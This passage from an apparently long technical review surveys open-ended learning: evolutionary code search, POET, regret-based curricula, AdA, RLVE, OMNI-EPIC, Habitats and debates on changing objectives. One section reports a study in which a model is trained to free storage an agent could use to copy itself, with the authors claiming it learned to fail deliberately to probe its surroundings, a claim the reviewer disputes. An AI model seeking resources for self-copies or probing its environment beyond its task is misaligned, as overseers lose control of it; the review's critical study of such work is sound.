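Its successors mostly change how the search works. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides its choices by the productivity of whole clades (an agent and its descendants). This addresses a weakness in the formula above, which uses an agent's own score to estimate its promise as an ancestor. Other systems also let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls these systems fully open-ended, but an agent that can change how it searches may still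 be searching for a higher score on the same test.

### Stagnation with a frozen model

An archive can also make a search less effective. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (Lu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied this in chip design, using a program called DREAMPlace that arranges a chip's components by gradient descent to keep the wires short while limiting overlap. A language model wrote the rule that sets the learning rate at each step. On average over 16 chips, two evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, both did worse than simply asking the same 8-billion-parameter model for a rule up to 16 times and keeping the best.

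Their explanation is that these systems put the model's earlier programs into the prompt, so its mistakes keep returning as input. In one run, the model attributed the remaining overlap between components to a learning rate that was falling too slowly. It added a rule that multiplied the rate by an extra factor of 0.95 at every step while the overlap remained too high. After 100 such steps, the rate is 0.4% of its starting value, compared with 61% under the standard schedule. The components stopped moving long before they had separated, and the remaining overlap looked like a reason to make the rate fall even faster.

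Lu and colleagues express the problem with Bayes' rule. Let A be the best program and C the earlier attempts in the prompt. For a given task,

P(A | C) / P(A) = P(C | A) / P(C)

If the attempts are full of reasoning that conflicts with the best program, C is less probable given A than it is otherwise. The ratio is then below 1, and the model is less likely to write A than if it had seen no attempts. Good attempts can help under the same equation, so stagnation depends on whether the model can recognise and correct its errors.

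The finding held for a second small model, and there are hints of it in GPT-5.5, a much stronger one. When GPT-5.5 simply wrote rules, the wires were 1.6% shorter on average than with DREAMPlace's usual settings. When it worked through Codex, an agent that repeatedly revises its own code, they were 9% longer, but two of the 16 chips account for most of that increase. The searches were also short, with at most 64 attempts in the main comparisons, and an evolutionary system might recover given more time.

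Lu and colleagues address this by updating the model as well as the archive. Their method, Population-Curated Policy Optimization, removes programs that differ only in comments or spacing, and keeps a near-copy only if it performs better than the original. At every step, the model writes new programs and trains on them with GRPO. At every second step, it also trains on four archived programs for each chip, chosen for a combination of good performance and structural difference from the model's recent programs. The four get advantages of 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 in order of performance. These are all positive, so even the fourth program becomes more likely.

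| Method | Average change in wire length, 4 training chips (%) | Average change, 12 other chips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Population-curated training, 8-billion-parameter model | −2.19 | −1.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.91 | −1.56 |
| GPT-4o | −1.70 | +0.80 |

The trained model nearly matched a much larger one, including on chips it had not trained on. With 64 attempts on each of four chips, it produced wires only 0.3% to 0.8% shorter than GRPO alone did. On four GPU kernels (short programs that carry out one computation on a graphics processor), its average speed-up was 8.27 times, compared with 6.41 for GRPO, 5.97 for OpenEvolve and 8.28 for GPT-5.5.

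Diversity seems to have contributed to the results. When each method had 16 attempts, a related method that reused only the best-performing programs ranked lower, as did a version that reused programs at random. The related method differs in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity. The study gives good evidence that evolution around a frozen model can stagnate in a specialised field, but weaker evidence that this combination of archive and gradient updates is the right solution.

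### Survival as a filter on training data

*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir et al., 2026) combines selection and gradient updates more simply. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct wrote code to free up storage space in a simulated computer network, space that an agent could in principle use for copies of itself. Only attempts that gained space survived, and all the model's outputs during those attempts became training data. Each round collected 4,500 examples, added 500 ordinary ones to limit forgetting, and fine-tuned the original model on all 5,000.

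Dodgson and colleagues say that this replaces rewards and objectives with survival. Mathematically, it is close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the surviving attempts follows the gradient of their log-probability. If f is 1 for an attempt that survives and 0 for any other, the average of that gradient is

E[f ∇ log p]

which is the reward gradient from the tic-tac-toe example. The match is exact only for fresh attempts by the current model, and this method also reuses old ones. But a rule that keeps whatever gains space still rewards gaining space, and the prompt tells the model that this is its goal. Nor did the model's own survival depend on it, since the researchers went on training a lineage after its performance had collapsed.

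Three lineages started from the same model, and each trained on all its own earlier data up to version 5. After that, one continued to do so, another used only data from its three most recent rounds, and the third used data from its three most successful rounds.

| Training data after version 5 | Version 1 (%) | Version 2 (%) | Version 5 (%) | Version 13 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 3.1 | 10.9 | 12.8 | 16.6 |
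| Three most recent rounds | 3.4 | 2.8 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Three most successful rounds | 4.3 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 5.7 |

The figures are the share of the available space that each version freed in separate tests. Dodgson and colleagues attribute the differences at version 13 to the choice of data, but chance could explain much of them. The lineages already differed by a factor of two at version 5, when their training had followed the same rules. Dodgson and colleagues also describe the second lineage as capable of indefinite improvement, although it freed 8.7% at version 8 and only 9.0% at version 13.

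It is also unclear how much selection contributed, because no lineage was trained on unfiltered attempts. In the first lineage, the share of code that ran without errors rose from 26% to 70% after one round of training. Practice with the task format might have produced part of that increase without any filter. The gains carried over to a Windows system, where the final version of the first lineage freed 15.7% of the space, compared with 3.6% for the untrained model.

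The models became less likely to write working code at the first attempt, even as more of their code ran successfully overall. The training data suggest that this happened because supervised training taught the models to copy faulty first drafts along with the corrections. A successful run that needed three corrections supplied more examples than one that needed none, and every example from a successful run counted equally. Dodgson and colleagues believe instead that the models had learned to fail on purpose, because error messages gave them information about their surroundings.

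The models' strategies also became less varied. New ones appeared occasionally, but the models merged or abandoned many more, and the attempts clustered around a few reliable methods. The filter did not favour unusual ways of freeing space over familiar ones, so a strategy that often succeeded supplied most of the next round's data and became even more common.

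## Generating tasks and rewards during training

Tasks that change as the learner improves need not run out, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed benchmark. But they help only if their difficulty suits the learner, because it learns little from tasks it always solves and usually nothing from tasks it never solves.

### Terrains that evolve with their walkers

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolves obstacle courses alongside the simulated robots that learn to cross them. Each robot has two legs, ten rangefinders that sense the terrain, and a small neural network that controls its joints. It earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. To solve a course, it must reach the far end with a score of at least 230.

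POET begins with a single pair, a flat course and a robot with random parameters. It then repeats four steps:

1. Once a robot scores 200 or more, POET makes altered copies of its course, for example with gaps that are 0.4 wider or stumps that are 0.2 taller.
2. It tries out an existing robot on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it gives priority to the most novel.
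3. It trains every robot on its own course, using evolution strategies.
4. At intervals, it tests each robot on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Suppose a robot scores 240 on a course with gaps up to 2 units wide. It might score 310 on a copy with narrower gaps, 130 on one with wider gaps, and 20 on one with wider gaps and tall stumps. Only the second copy passes the filter. Once a robot has mastered that copy, one of its descendants may add tall stumps to the wide gaps. The main experiments kept at most 20 courses at a time and dropped the oldest to make room.

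The transfers between courses mattered a great deal. In one run, the robot on the flat course had settled into a kneeling shuffle. A mutated copy of the course had small stumps, and the robot there eventually learned to stand up and jump over them. A copy of this robot then replaced the kneeling one on the flat course and reached a score of 349, whereas the kneeling robot reached only 309 with the same amount of training. In three runs without transfers, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest of three categories.

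Wang and colleagues also tested whether robots could learn POET's courses directly. They trained five new robots on each of three courses, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps, using the same evolution strategies. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, respectively. The robots had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop, which avoided the penalty for falling. In a second test, they trained each robot on a direct curriculum, which started on flat ground and made the obstacles harder step by step towards the target course. This often worked for the easiest category of course but not for the two harder ones.

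Both tests favour POET, because the targets came from courses it had already solved rather than courses someone else had chosen. The direct curriculum also had only as many training steps as POET used on the target's own line of ancestors, excluding the rest of the run. A full run trained up to 20 robots at once and took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The networks had only about 2,800 parameters, so the failure of direct training in 2019 is weak evidence of what current methods could learn directly.

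POET varies its terrains, but the kinds of obstacle, the scoring rule and the score limits of 50 and 300 stay fixed. It can widen a gap, for example, but not add a new kind of obstacle such as a river. *Enhanced POET* (2020), the follow-up, acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

### Difficulty and regret

Someone has to choose limits like 50 and 300 for each new robot and scoring rule. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used regret to select suitable tasks automatically. Regret here means the best achievable score on a task minus the learner's score. Unlike dynamic regret, it concerns a single task and does not add up losses over time.

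Regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's score, is a better guide than difficulty for choosing training tasks. Suppose a learner faces three mazes. In the first, a wall cuts off the goal. The learner has mastered the second and solves the third 30% of the time. Choosing by difficulty would select the first maze, which is impossible to solve. Choosing by regret would select the third, because the learner can still improve there.

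| Maze | Best possible success rate | Learner's success rate | Difficulty (1 − learner's rate) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A generator that maximises difficulty will choose impossible mazes, which the agent learns nothing from, whereas maximising regret favours mazes the agent can learn to solve. Random generation does not push towards impossible tasks, but it rarely produces a structure as complex as a maze.

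The best achievable score is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second learner. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks. The generator places the obstacles, and both learners then attempt the resulting maze several times. The generator's reward is

(best score of the second learner) − (average score of the first)

The generator's reward is the second learner's score minus the first's. The second learner is trained to raise this difference and the first to lower it. The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both learners score zero. It also gets none for a maze that both have mastered, so it has to find harder ones as the first learner improves.

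If the three networks reach an equilibrium, the first learner's worst regret on any maze is as small as possible. But gradient steps may never reach an equilibrium, as with the two learners circling around (0, 0). The estimate can also miss good tasks, since a solvable maze that neither learner can solve gets the same estimate as an impossible one. Dennis and colleagues report that learners trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar environments than learners trained on random or maximally difficult ones. The designer still decides which features of the environment the generator can change.

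PAIRED's estimate does not always measure a difference in skill. Suppose both learners solve a maze with probability p and each makes two attempts. The second learner succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)², so the generator's average reward is

1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p)

The two learners are equally good, but the generator still receives a reward whenever their success is uncertain. This reward is largest when they solve half of their attempts.

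### Sampling by success rate

Later methods mostly dropped the second learner and estimated regret from the first learner's own predictions. One common estimate is the learner's best score so far on a task minus the score it now predicts. Poor predictions make this estimate misleading. If a robot always solves a maze, scoring 1, but predicts only 0.6 because it cannot see the goal, its estimated regret is 0.4 even though its true regret is zero.

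*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked two such estimates on 2,500 navigation tasks that covered the full range of success rates. The first, described above, was slightly higher for tasks the robot solved more often, but it did not correlate with p(1 − p), the paper's measure of how much the robot could learn from a task. The second correlated weakly with p(1 − p) but was so noisy that it also gave high priority to mastered tasks. As a result, the robots spent much of their training on tasks they could already do.

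Their alternative uses p(1 − p) directly, where p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement. The product is also the reward variance, which made questions solved half the time the most useful ones in R-Zero. With the default settings, the method tests the learner on 5,000 random tasks and stores the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). It draws half of its training tasks from this store and half at random, and refills the store after 50 updates.

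To compare methods, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable tasks and found those each trained robot did worst on. They then retested each robot on these tasks so that bad luck in the first test would not count against it. On single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success rates over the full set, but sampling by p(1 − p) did better on the worst tasks. It also outperformed the regret-based methods in the three other settings they tried, although in one of them most methods were about equal on the usual hand-designed tests.

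These results are evidence against the estimates of regret more than against regret itself. When the researchers removed all impossible tasks and ranked the rest by 1 − p, which is close to true regret, the results matched those of their own method. With impossible tasks included, the same ranking did poorly. Regret and p(1 − p) differ most on a solvable task that the learner has never solved. Its regret is 1 and its p(1 − p) is 0, so sampling by p(1 − p) skips it until practice on easier tasks leads to an occasional success.

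Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness in the environment. It needs many extra trial runs, which took little time only because their simulators were very fast. It also relies on a fixed generator of random tasks, which is a problem if very few of them are valid.

### Adapting within a few trials

DeepMind used a regret-based curriculum on a much larger scale to train AdA, the agent to which Hughes and colleagues assigned an open-ended horizon of about a month. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the system. AdA's tasks take place in XLand, a simulated 3D world that DeepMind introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021).

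An XLand task combines a landscape, a goal and sometimes other players. The 2023 version added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a single purple cube when they come close. The agent often cannot see the rules and has to discover them by experiment. More than 10⁴⁰ tasks are possible, and the main single-player agent trained on a pool of 25 billion.

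During training, AdA gets one to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets between trials, but AdA keeps its memory. Through gradient updates on many such tasks, it learns to find out the rules in early trials and exploit them in later ones. At test time its parameters stay fixed, so any improvement from one trial to the next comes from memory.

DeepMind compared two ways of choosing tasks for AdA. One filtered out tasks that were too easy or too hard, based on the scores of AdA and of a player that did nothing. The other kept an archive of tasks with high estimated regret on the last trial. Under both methods, the selected tasks became more complex as AdA improved, although neither method was designed to increase complexity.

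AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks from the same distribution. DeepMind also compared it with people on 30 hand-designed tasks, and both improved at a similar rate over successive trials. The comparison of overall scores is less reliable because the human players reported lag. AdA failed some tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that rarely arises in XLand.

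The team then varied one part of the system at a time:

| Part | Result |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Both curricula did much better than uniform sampling, and the regret-based one did best |
| Memory | A network that could attend to past experience adapted, while a plain recurrent network did not |
| Number of tasks | A pool of 25 billion gave better results than one of 200 million, especially for the larger model |
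| Size of model | Larger models did better, especially with more trials |

The team ran each version only once, citing low variation between runs. The advantage of the regret-based curriculum may be consistent with the later findings of Rutherford and colleagues. Most random XLand tasks are probably too hard or too easy, so even a rough estimate could help by removing many of them. DeepMind also used different estimates from those in the later study.

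The curriculum may have helped both by removing useless tasks and by changing the selection as AdA learned, and the comparison with uniform sampling does not separate these effects. A useful control would train a new agent on all the tasks the curriculum selected during a run, presented in random order. If this agent did as well, the benefit would come from better tasks and not from changing them over time. The pool of tasks, the language for describing goals and the rule for selecting tasks were all fixed in advance.

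### Adaptive difficulty for language models

Reinforcement learning for language models faces the same problem, because GRPO needs answers to the same question to earn different rewards. If the model gives eight answers per question, all eight earn the same reward less than 1% of the time when its success rate is 0.5, but 66% of the time when it is 0.95 and 92% when it is 0.99. A fixed set of questions therefore becomes less useful as the model improves.

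*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 hand-written programs, called environments. Each program generates an unlimited number of problems of one kind, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku puzzles, and checks the answers. Unlike the proposer in self-play, these programs do not learn. Each has its own range of difficulty levels, which starts at level zero. When the model correctly answers at least 90% of the problems at the highest level in the range, the next level is added. The easiest levels are dropped when the range becomes too wide.

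The researchers compared adaptive difficulty with fixed difficulty ranges by training a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and multiplication. When the range covered only levels 0 and 1, the model soon mastered every problem and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, it kept learning, but few problems were at a useful difficulty. Their training algorithm discards questions whose answers all earn the same reward and draws more until the batch is full, so a poor range mainly wastes computation. Adaptive difficulty matched or outperformed a fixed range of 0 to 20, even on test problems from exactly that range.

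Zeng and colleagues then trained each of four models on 256 environments at once. Adaptive difficulty again did better than a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every case, but the fixed range is a weak baseline. After 400 steps, the adaptive settings had reached levels between 0 and 12, depending on the environment. If a model reaches only level 3 in one environment, about four fifths of the problems from a range of 0 to 20 are above that level. A stronger baseline would train from the start on a mix of the levels that the adaptive run reached in each environment. Zeng and colleagues point out that nobody would know these levels beforehand, which is a good practical reason to adapt. But this doesn't settle whether raising the difficulty gradually helps in itself.

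Models trained on 256 environments did better on 50 unseen ones than models trained on 16, 4 or 1, even though a single environment can supply endless problems. In the main test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original data gained 3.37 percentage points on six benchmarks when it trained on all 400 environments. Continued training on the original data added 0.49 points and used more than three times the computation. The environments provided both new material and adaptive difficulty, so the test does not show how much each contributed.

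Other comparisons with a fixed mix are less consistent. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an NVIDIA language model trained on tasks that became harder over time, while the share of each subject stayed the same. Random sampling with the same shares favoured easy tasks, and the model failed to learn the harder ones well. *AdaCuRL* (2025) reports better test results with an adaptive curriculum than with shuffled data. But its method also changes the reference model that limits how far training can move the model, so the order of the data may not explain the whole difference.

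Training on tasks in a fixed order of difficulty can work less well than training on a mixture. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared the two approaches on logic problems. Models trained on a uniform mixture were 3.7 percentage points more accurate than models trained in three blocks from easy to hard when the problems differed in complexity, and 6.1 points more accurate when the problems differed in the depth of reasoning. Training from hard to easy also did worse than the mixture, by 2.0 and 4.3 points. A plausible reason is that models forget earlier tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that a fixed order can cause this forgetting or make a model overfit to the easy tasks, and instead gradually changes the proportions of easy and hard tasks.

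The best schedule also depends on the subject. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) compared an easy-to-hard curriculum, a random mixture and a half-and-half combination of the two on Sudoku, programming and mathematics. The curriculum did best on Sudoku, but no schedule was best on all three. Some developers therefore adapt only part of the training. In each training batch for *UI-Mate* (2026), a model that operates software through its graphical interface, some tasks follow the original mix of applications and the rest come from applications where the model has recently done badly.

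Together, these results support matching difficulty to the learner when a fixed mix would contain many useless tasks. They give much weaker support to presenting tasks in a predetermined order from easy to hard.

### Environments written by a language model

Zeng and colleagues wrote their environments by hand because the language models they tried often produced unclear questions or unreliable checkers. A system that writes its own environments could in principle produce a much wider range of tasks, but it would need a way to decide which are worth learning. Success rates alone are not enough, because a robot could practise kicking a ball into a goal from endless slightly different positions, and almost all of these tasks would be pointless even though the robot could learn them.

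*OMNI* (2023) used a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting. Choosing tasks this way worked better than sampling them uniformly or choosing them by learning progress alone, but the tasks still came from a narrow, predefined range. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to tasks that a language model writes as code.

One system keeps an archive of tasks that its simulated robots have learned or failed to learn. In each round, it picks a task at random and shows a language model the tasks most similar to it. The model proposes a new task in ordinary language, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. A language model then writes the code for the environment, including the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the code doesn't run, the error message goes back to the model, which has up to five tries to fix it.

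The system then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if the model rates it as uninteresting. Otherwise, a robot trains on the task by reinforcement learning, and an automatic detector checks whether the robot has succeeded. The system revises failed tasks a limited number of times and stores those that still fail, so that it can take into account what is too hard when proposing later tasks.

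Faldor and colleagues present this as a step towards a system that could generate any learning environment a computer can simulate. Their version wrote code for a single physics simulator and trained a robot with six possible actions. The language models that judged whether tasks were interesting stayed the same, so the search could only follow the idea of interest they had learned from human text. The paper shows that the system can produce varied tasks and adjust them to what the robots have learned. But each task has its own specialist robot, so a growing archive is not evidence that any one robot is becoming more capable overall.

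Faldor and colleagues also mention world models, networks that generate game environments without hand-written code. They note that researchers had mostly used these models to create levels and had not yet trained agents in them or adapted the difficulty.

### Evolving the reward

OMNI-EPIC changes the world and the reward together, while *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) keeps the world fixed and evolves only the reward. Each member of the population pairs a reward, written as a short Python program, with a policy trained to maximise it. The policies never train on the environment's usual reward, if it has one.

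In every generation, the system scores each policy under each reward. A member survives only if its policy gets the highest score on its own reward and also does better than random actions. Suppose a simulated cheetah has learned three behaviours:

| Policy | Reward for running | Reward for jumping | Reward for leaning forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Jumper | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Leaner | 4 | 1 | 5 |
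| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rule keeps the runner and the jumper. It removes the leaner and its reward because the runner leans further forward than the policy trained to lean. In general, it removes a reward if the learner cannot master it with the available training, or if another policy already performs the rewarded behaviour better. It does not measure whether a behaviour is useful.

Two language-model roles then create new rewards. The planner receives the table of scores, the survivors and two summary measures: how well policies do on their own rewards and how much their scores differ. It decides how many new rewards to create, chooses up to three parents for each, and describes the change to make. It is instructed to propose more radical changes if the policies are skilled but too similar, and simpler rewards if they are varied but unskilled. The mutator turns each description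 into code, with up to four attempts to produce a program that runs. A new policy with random parameters then trains on the new reward, while the survivors stay frozen. Plasticity loss cannot build up because no network has to learn a second objective.

Bolouri and colleagues tested the system on a small card game and three simulated bodies, with three runs of each. The simulated cheetah learned to gallop backwards, crawl and jump on the spot. In one run of the card game, a versatile policy replaced the specialists for several rewards, and the population shrank. The planner then proposed rewards with new combinations of patterns and arithmetic, and variety returned. As in other forms of coevolution, survival depended on which rivals were present, even though the survival rule never changed.

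In the final generation, the average diversity score was 0.38 with the planner, 0.22 without it, and 0.16 for a version that wrote each reward independently. These scores are hard to compare because each method measured diversity using its own rewards. The planner also set the number of rewards, while the other versions created one per survivor, so the total amount of training differed.

A better test used ten card-game objectives that the researchers had fixed before evolution began. They took 15 surviving policies from each run, froze them, and trained a new policy to choose among them. They compared the result with policies trained from scratch on each objective for 20,000 episodes. The table shows the stored policies' win rate, so 0.5 means a tie.

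| Source of the stored policies | Training episodes on the new objective | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Habitats* | 5,000 | 0.467 |
| *Habitats* | 10,000 | 0.617 |
| Version without the planner | 10,000 | 0.533 |
| Independently written rewards | 10,000 | 0.467 |

After half as much training on the new objective, the policies from *Habitats* won more often than they lost. The count leaves out the work of evolving them, which would be worthwhile only if people reused the policies for enough objectives. The evidence for the planner is also thin. With ten objectives and three runs, the gap between 0.617 and 0.533 is about two and a half wins out of 30. The card game has only 6,561 possible states.

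Bolouri and colleagues expect more capable language models to produce more diverse behaviours. In the card game, the strongest model they tried, Gemini 4 Argon, gave the highest diversity, at 0.80, but Gemini 3.8 Flash gave less than the older Gemini 3.5 Flash. The environments, training method and survival rule stayed the same, and the researchers do not claim that their system could keep evolving without limit.

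## Does training need changing pressures? The argument, premise by premise

The rewards in *Habitats* evolved, but the rule for keeping or discarding them never changed. Natural selection may have had no such fixed rule. This possible difference is the starting point of an argument that AI training needs changing pressures to produce minds as adaptable as ours. The argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection had no fixed target.
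2. Changes in what it favoured produced adaptable minds.
3. Training on fixed objectives cannot produce minds that adaptable.
4. Developers can build changing pressures into training.

The conclusion that training needs changing pressures depends mostly on the claim about fixed objectives. The history of life is some evidence for that claim, but even a complete account of how evolution produced minds would not prove that no other method can produce them.

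### What natural selection favoured

Biologists use fitness to describe the strength of selection. In its simplest form, fitness is the average number of offspring that carriers of a gene variant leave. The writer Kaj Sotala argues that the target of selection is the trait itself, and that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours the trait rather than something evolution was maximising.

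He illustrates this with a breeder who wants pale moths. Suppose one gene controls colour and has a light and a dark variant. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two light copies, 48 carry one of each, and 16 carry two dark copies. The breeder judges by eye and lets all 36 of the first group breed, along with 36 of the second and 8 of the third. If each breeding moth contributes 100 egg or sperm cells, the original 120 light copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. The light variant therefore has a fitness of 45 and the dark one 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and these fitness values only measure how much that selection favoured it. They would be the same if birds had eaten the moths that the breeder rejected.

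In nature, selection can favour a trait at one time and its loss at another. Some bacteria make a toxin and an antidote that protects them from it. Making each takes energy, but while these bacteria are rare, the toxin's benefit outweighs the energy used because it kills their competitors. Once all the survivors have the antidote, the toxin no longer kills anything, and bacteria that stop making it reproduce faster. When the toxin has disappeared, making the antidote wastes energy too. After most bacteria have lost the antidote, a strain that makes both can take over again.

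Sotala's critics reply that the criterion was always reproduction and only the tactics changed. A trick may help a Go program early in training and stop helping once its opponents learn the defence, but training always rewards the program for winning. Sotala answers that the bacteria are more like a Go program that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, and then for losing.

This answer overstates the difference. The bacteria compete as in rock-paper-scissors. Toxin makers beat unprotected bacteria, bacteria with only the antidote beat toxin makers, and unprotected bacteria beat those that still use energy to make the antidote. Playing paper can be a good choice at one time and a bad one later, even though the rules haven't changed. Sotala uses "objective" to mean the score against the current opponents, while his critics use it to mean the fixed rules, the same two senses as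 in the Go example.

Evolution still differs from a fixed objective in one respect. A Go program's designers can choose an unchanging score, such as its win rate against a fixed panel, and check whether training raises it. For evolution, the obvious candidate is the average number of offspring, but selection can lower that number. Sotala takes an example from a biology textbook in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. To put invented numbers on it, let p be the share of plants with trunks, and suppose that a tree leaves 4 − 2p offspring and a bush 3 − 2p. Trees always leave one more than bushes, so they take over. But the average over all the plants is

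p(4 − 2p) + (1 − p)(3 − 2p) = 3 − p

which falls from 3 to 2 as they do so.

The premise therefore holds if "target" means the traits that selection favours. But self-play has no fixed target in that sense either, even when it uses gradient descent. So the premise distinguishes natural selection from training on a fixed set of labelled pictures, but not from gradient training in general.

### Change, variety, scale and time

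Bacteria have faced changing pressures for billions of years without evolving minds, so change alone is not enough. The ancestors of animals with adaptable minds also lived in many different habitats, in large populations and over a very long time, and any of these factors might matter more than change.

Variety is easy to confuse with change. A species that lives in both forest and grassland faces variety, while a species whose forest slowly turns into grassland faces change. Either might favour flexible behaviour. We can't cleanly separate their effects in the history of life on Earth, because variety and change occurred together and life evolved here only once.

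Experiments can separate the effect of changing tasks from the effect of having varied tasks by presenting the same tasks either in sequence or mixed together, with equal computation. The results so far depend on the learner. In the linear model of modularly varying goals, training on both goals at once removed the slow directions just as well as switching between them did. Sandbrink and colleagues' gated network specialised more when each task stayed in force for longer. Change can therefore help a learner that is able to store what it learns in each phase, though both experiments used systems far simpler than a mind.

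Quintin Pope (2023) offers an explanation of human abilities in which changing selection has no special role. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* discusses the idea that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did. Other animals lose most of what they learn when they die, while humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, so it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if one ten-thousandth of that learning reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

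This estimate assumes that one update in a brain accumulates at least as much information as one generation of selection, which is hard to check. It also does not explain how humans became able to learn and share so much, and changing pressures may have contributed to that. But if Pope is right, much of what people can do today comes from accumulated learning, and selection only has to account for the ability to accumulate it.

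### A world bigger than the agent

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make another argument for constant adaptation, one that does not rely on biology. They call it the big world hypothesis. As *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises it, the world is orders of magnitude larger than any agent in it, so it looks constantly changing to the agent.

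Suppose a road climbs steadily past 100 markers, from an altitude of 1 metre at marker 1 to 100 metres at marker 100. A program has to predict the altitude of the next marker but can store only one number. The best fixed number is 50.5, which gives an average squared error of about 833. If the program replaces its number with the latest altitude at every marker, it is always wrong by 1 metre, for a squared error of 1. The road never changes, but the program has to keep learning because it cannot store the whole road. A program with room for 100 numbers could learn all the altitudes once and stop.

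Sutton and Javed believe that no agent will ever be large enough to stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so every approximation needs continuous updating. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) derives two requirements for a test environment from this idea. Greater capacity should keep helping without diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning. The road example fails both because a program that can store 100 numbers gains nothing from more capacity or further learning.

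Limiting an agent's memory or computing power can make the world bigger than the agent, but such limits are somewhat arbitrary. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead place the agent inside its environment. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules can simulate any computer program, so a finite patch of the grid could in principle be an agent, and the grid around it would always be larger.

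Lewandowski and colleagues then define an objective called interactivity. An agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex but becomes predictable from its past experience. They estimate this by measuring how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction error compared with a version that has stopped learning. The agent therefore has to keep seeking out things it can learn but has not yet learned. In their tests, deep linear networks sustained more interactivity as they grew, whereas deep nonlinear networks, the kind used in practice, struggled to sustain it.

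They conclude that any agent that stops learning is suboptimal, whatever its capacity. This is true for interactivity, but their practical measure almost guarantees it, because it compares an agent with a version of itself that has stopped learning. An agent that stops learning could still be good at driving or chemistry if enough of the task fits into its memory, and more capable systems can fit more.

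The big world argument also supports the need for continued learning, not for changing objectives. The program on the road minimises the same squared error at every marker, and interactivity is a fixed objective that leads agents to create their own changing experience. Continued learning doesn't always require changing the parameters either, since AdA adapted to new tasks using only its memory.

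The case for continued learning is clearest for deployed systems, because their developers cannot fully anticipate the conditions they will face. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual. It also recommends counting hyperparameter tuning, such as choosing the step size, as part of deployment. Otherwise, a method can look good at continual learning because its developers tuned it in a hidden offline phase before deployment.

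### Whether fixed objectives are enough

Hughes and colleagues make the best-known argument that today's training falls short. A superhuman AI would by definition do a wide range of tasks better than any person. People make discoveries, so a superhuman AI would have to be open-ended for human observers. They argue that a model trained once on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended, because its output eventually stops being novel.

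They accept that the data a superhuman system had trained on would, in principle, form a fixed dataset once training ended, but they claim that nobody could efficiently collect such a dataset in advance. Written records usually preserve a finished idea and little about the failed attempts and tests that led to it. To keep producing novelty, a system also has to respond to what it has already produced and to what its audience now expects. They recommend something closer to the scientific method, in which a system forms hypotheses, tests them against evidence and learns from the results.

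This argument is against fixed data, but the premise is about fixed objectives. A system can keep collecting new data endlessly while its reward stays the same. AlphaGo, which the paper gives as an example of an open-ended system, trained to win a game with fixed rules. Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended bandit also has a fixed reward rule. Even if superhuman AI must be open-ended, its objective may not have to change.

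Hughes and colleagues also predicted in 2024 that improvement from scaling up models trained on passive data would soon level off. Later progress is a poor test of this prediction, because developers no longer rely on passive data alone. The language models described earlier also learned from their own attempts, through several stages of reinforcement learning.

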